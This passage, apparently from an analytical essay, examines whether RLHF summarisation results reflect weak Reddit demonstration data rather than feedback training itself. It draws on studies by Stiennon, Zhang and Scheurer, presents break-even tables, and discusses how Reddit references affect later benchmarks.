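On news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7 and the Reddit-trained supervised model of the same size scored 4.41. Length explains part of the difference, since the feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the supervised model's averaged 127. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 characters raised the rating by 0.38 points for the supervised model and by 0.87 for the feedback model. At those rates, the 48 extra characters account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or about a fifth to a half of the gap.

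The Reddit demonstrations may explain some of the rest. A pretrained model of the same size, with no training on Reddit summaries, scored 4.6 on news, slightly more than the supervised model. The comparison was not quite fair, because the pretrained model's prompt included example articles with good summaries, which the supervised model did not have. At 1.3 billion parameters, the supervised model scored higher, 4.26 to 4.11. Still, learning to imitate Reddit users seems to have helped the larger model little on news. A model trained on the labellers' own summaries might have transferred better, and without that baseline the third claim can't be extended to supervised training in general.

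The feedback model's rating was also close to the 5.4 given to a model fine-tuned on news summaries. That model's summaries averaged 300 characters and were rated nearly as high as the highlights it learned from, which scored 5.54. If its rating fell by 0.37 points for every 100 characters removed, as the researchers' estimate implies, it would score about 4.9 at the feedback model's length. The feedback model therefore did well compared with a model that imitated highlights, but a model trained on high-quality news summaries could have scored higher than that one.

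The reward model provides evidence of transfer that does not depend on any supervised summariser. Although it had learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries, its larger version agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The standard it had learned from Reddit therefore carried over to news, at least when judged by the same pool of labellers.

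### News summaries from paid writers

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence on how much better news demonstrations could have been. Six freelance writers received $4 for each article they summarised in about 50 words. Three writers summarised each of 100 articles, half from the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection and half from XSum, the BBC collection. Crowd workers then rated a sample of these summaries on the same scales they had used for the original references and for summaries by Instruct Davinci, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

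| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Ordinary paid writers could thus write much better summaries than the references researchers had been using to train news summarisers. The writers nearly tied with Instruct Davinci, but that result is specific to the models of 2023. Liu and colleagues' annotators later ranked human references above summaries by newer models.

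Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor references may explain why fine-tuned models did worse than instruction-tuned ones, and say they cannot rule out much better results from fine-tuning on better data. They did not test this, and 100 articles would have been few to train on. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues retrained a model on better references, but did not use human judges to evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can reproduce the faults of examples in its prompt without any training. When they put five XSum references in Instruct Davinci's prompt, its faithfulness on XSum articles fell from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. XSum references are fairly coherent but often unfaithful, so the model seems to have imitated both qualities. With five references from the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection, which are more faithful, the model's faithfulness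 barely changed.

### ROUGE depends on its references

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used the same best-of-N procedure with ROUGE and with the reward model, so the fourth claim does not need another supervised model, but it does depend on the references. Copying the reference guarantees a perfect ROUGE score, but a copy can only tie with the original. Selecting by ROUGE therefore pulls summaries towards a 50% win rate, which is also the limit for a perfect imitator. A reward model can prefer a summary that is better than the reference. If careful writers had supplied the references, the target for ROUGE would also have been higher.

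Better references can also make ROUGE a better guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues ranked summarisation systems by human ratings of faithfulness and by ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With the original XSum references, tau was −0.27, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. With the freelance writers' summaries as references, tau was clearly positive. This was a small test of one quality on one dataset.

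Some of the reward model's advantages would remain with perfect references. ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order, while the reward model's scores changed when Stiennon and colleagues shuffled the sentences. ROUGE also needs a reference summary, so a developer cannot use it to choose among summaries of a post that lacks one. The reward model is therefore still useful in practice, although the size of its win in 2020 may partly reflect the quality of the Reddit summaries.

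### A break-even calculation

We can estimate how much better than the Reddit references new demonstrations would have to be for a supervised model trained on them to match the feedback model. On a Bradley-Terry scale with the Reddit references at zero, the new demonstrations score $g$, the feedback model scores $f$, and a supervised model scores $s$ lower than its demonstrations. The two models match when $g - s = f$.

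The 13-billion-parameter supervised model's 43% win rate gives $s = 0.28$, and the smaller feedback model's 61% gives $f = 0.45$. The score that the new demonstrations need, and the matching win rate, are

$$g = f + s = 0.73, \qquad \sigma(0.73) \approx 67\%$$

Judges would therefore have to prefer the new demonstrations to the Reddit ones about 67% of the time. The same steps give the thresholds for the larger feedback model.

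| Feedback result to match | Score $f$ | Required score $g$ | Required preference over Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 67% |
| 65% (6.7 billion, adjusted for length) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 70% (6.7 billion, unadjusted) | 0.85 | 1.13 | 76% |

The calculation assumes that people's preferences fit a single scale, which Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. When six annotators compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's, the two tied overall, but individual annotators had different and stable preferences. Agreement between annotators was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator, who had also written summaries mostly in their own words, preferred the model's more heavily copied summaries 57% of the time. If this is common, having the same people write and judge would not guarantee that their writing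 meets the standard they judge by.

A further assumption is that the shortfall stays at 0.28 when the demonstrations improve. It could shrink if careful summaries are more consistent and so easier to imitate, or grow if they depend on skills that the model lacks. The figures are also not fully comparable, because the 65% is adjusted for length but the 43% used to calculate the shortfall is not. And the shortfall comes from a model twice the size of the larger feedback model, which gives imitation a slight advantage in two of the three rows.

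### New summaries of Reddit posts

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues later collected almost exactly the demonstrations that the 2020 experiment lacked, for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They hired 31 experienced annotators through a data-labelling company. For each of 5,000 training posts from the Reddit collection, one annotator compared two model-written summaries, commented on the main fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The data and human evaluations together cost $40,000.

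Judges preferred the new summaries to the Reddit users' own 72.0% of the time (standard error 3.2 points), a lead of 0.94 log-odds. A supervised model that fell 0.28 log-odds short of the new summaries would beat the Reddit summaries 66% of the time. That would match the smaller feedback model and the length-adjusted result for the larger one, but not the larger model's unadjusted 70%. The 72% figure is only one point above the middle threshold, and the range within two standard errors of it, 66% to 78%, includes all three thresholds.

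Accounting for length makes the result less favourable to imitation. The new summaries averaged 41.0 tokens, compared with 32.5 for the Reddit ones. Scheurer and colleagues do not report a length-adjusted version of the 72%, but the length adjustment for the larger feedback model in 2020 lowered its result by 0.23 log-odds. A reduction of the same size would lower 72% to 67%, below the 71% needed to match the length-adjusted feedback model.

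The judges were also different people. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on 5,000 of the new comparisons predicted 73.4% of the new annotators' choices but only 61.9% of the choices made by OpenAI's labellers. The same model trained on 90,000 of OpenAI's comparisons predicted 69.3% of the choices by OpenAI's labellers and 68.6% of those by the new annotators. This does not prove that the two groups had different standards, because they had compared summaries by different models. But OpenAI's labellers might not have preferred the new summaries exactly 72% of the time.

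### What a model learned from the new summaries

Scheurer and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 5,000 new summaries, so we can check the assumed shortfall. Annotators preferred the model's output to the new human summaries only 28.9% of the time in one evaluation and 35.4% in another. These are shortfalls of 0.90 and 0.60 log-odds, two to three times the 0.28 assumed in the calculation, and a larger shortfall raises every threshold.

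| Feedback result to match | Required preference if $s$ = 0.28 | If $s$ = 0.60 | If $s$ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 65% | 71% | 77% | 82% |
| 70% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

With either measured shortfall, summaries that people prefer 72% of the time fall below all three thresholds. The fine-tuned GPT-3 would beat the Reddit references about 51% or 58% of the time, compared with 61% for the much smaller 2020 feedback model.

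However, this model probably did worse than a well-resourced supervised baseline would have. It learned from 5,000 examples, while the 2020 models had about 117,000. Scheurer and colleagues found that a comparison took 61.5 seconds on average and writing a summary took 195.5. At those rates, the time spent on OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would have produced about 20,400 summaries, roughly four times the 5,000 used here. Scheurer and colleagues also sampled summaries at a temperature of 1.0, discarding only the least probable tokens, whereas OpenAI's team had found that its models did best at zero. Choosing more probable words would probably have reduced the shortfall.

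The same study also measures the effect of demonstration quality more directly. Its annotators had commented on summaries by FeedME, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on those summaries. FeedME's summaries beat the human ones only 22.5% of the time, a gap of about 1.2 log-odds. But the model trained on human summaries had a win rate of 28.9%, compared with 27.3% for the model trained on FeedME's. Much better demonstrations improved the model by less than 0.1 log-odds, which is within the margin of error.

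The two models may have been so close because text by people is harder for a language model to imitate. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had an average loss of 1.61 on the human summaries and 1.19 on FeedME's, so FeedME's wording was more predictable to it. If so, the result understates what careful human summaries would add over Reddit summaries, which people also wrote and which vary more. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on the Reddit originals, so its results can't show whether this is true.

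### Written comments and comparisons

The study was mainly meant to test the annotators' written comments as training data. FeedME revised each of its summaries five times in response to the comment and chose the revision that best addressed it. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions with ordinary supervised learning. The resulting model had a win rate of 31.3% against the human summaries, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on those human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that comments work better than demonstrations, but the difference is about one standard error, and in the second evaluation the win rates were even closer, at 36.0% and 35.4%. Comments also took 182.5 seconds each to write, almost as long as summaries.

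Using comparisons gave better results with less labour. The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons and used it to choose the best of 64 FeedME summaries. The table shows the results of the second evaluation as win rates against the Reddit references, converted by adding the 0.94 log-odds between the two sets of human summaries.

| System | Win rate against the new human summaries | Implied win rate against the Reddit references |
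|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 35.4% | 58% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 36.0% | 59% |
| FeedME, best of 64 | 45.1% | 68% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions, best of 64 | 50.8% | 73% |

At the measured speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 summaries about 272. This is the closest thing to an equal-labour test on the Reddit task, and feedback did better with less than a third of the labour. In the book experiment, comparisons also improved on careful demonstrations with less labour.

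The test was still uneven. FeedME had already learned from OpenAI's human data, while the GPT-3 model had not, and OpenAI did not allow Scheurer and colleagues to fine-tune FeedME. Best-of-64 also uses far more computation for each summary. The fairest addition would have been to apply best-of-64 to the model trained on human summaries. If that had also reached about 50%, the written summaries would have been as useful a starting point as the revisions, and both would have benefited from the comparisons.

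### Why repeating the experiment does not remove the confound

The 2024 reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, covers three model sizes with four random seeds each. With GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of humans, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat the references nearly 80% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 70%, because changing the judge can move a win rate by several points.

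The reproduction does remove some other doubts. Its reinforcement learning used the same 116,722 posts as its supervised training, whereas OpenAI's used many more, so the extra posts are not necessary for a large gain. The use of four seeds makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the runs also show that the gain is not automatic. In two of the runs with the smallest model, the summariser drifted so far that it ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its output less than 20% of the time even though the reward had gone up.

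Every supervised model in the reproduction learned from the Reddit summaries, and the judge compared every model's summaries with Reddit summaries. No number of exact reproductions would determine $g$ in the break-even calculation, because they would all use the same demonstrations.

A useful reproduction would add two supervised models, one trained on Scheurer and colleagues' 5,000 summaries, which are public, and the other on the Reddit summaries of the same posts. Comparing them would isolate the effect of the data at a fixed number of examples, and no one would have to write new summaries.

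### Later papers that use the Reddit summaries

The Reddit task has become one of the most popular benchmarks for feedback training, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Papers that use it usually use the Reddit summaries both as demonstrations for the supervised model and as the comparison summaries when calculating the win rate.

Comparing models with the Reddit reference summaries makes the models look closer to careful human writing than they are. The newly written summaries beat the Reddit ones by 0.94 log-odds, so subtracting 0.94 from a model's log-odds against the Reddit summaries roughly converts them to log-odds against the newly written ones.

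| Win rate against Reddit references | Implied win rate against careful human summaries |
|---|---|
| 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 61% | 38% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 61% |

By this conversion, OpenAI's best model of 2020 would roughly tie with careful annotators, and a model that ties with the Reddit users would lose to the annotators almost three times out of four. The conversion has the same weaknesses as the break-even calculation, and it applies only to human judges with similar standards.

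The effect is visible in the language-feedback project. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported "roughly human-level summarization ability" from 100 samples of feedback, with the Reddit summaries as the human standard. In 2023, with new human summaries as the standard, a model trained on 100 samples did worse than FeedME, and the best system needed 5,000 samples and a reward model to tie with the human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues attribute some of the change to the feedback, which they wrote themselves in 2022 and crowd workers wrote in 2023. But the harder standard alone would lower a 50% win rate to about 28%.

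The use of Reddit summaries as demonstrations matters most when a paper compares a feedback method with plain supervised training. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* reports wins over a supervised summariser, and these wins, like OpenAI's, measure an improvement over imitating Reddit users. The same applies to Raghavendra and colleagues' summarisation result.

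The confound affects comparisons between two feedback methods less. If DPO and PPO start from the same supervised model and judges compare their summaries directly, poor demonstrations handicap both methods, and the reference summaries don't affect the result. A better starting model could still change the ranking, since one method may be better at removing the faults that Reddit users introduced and the other at improving summaries that are already good.
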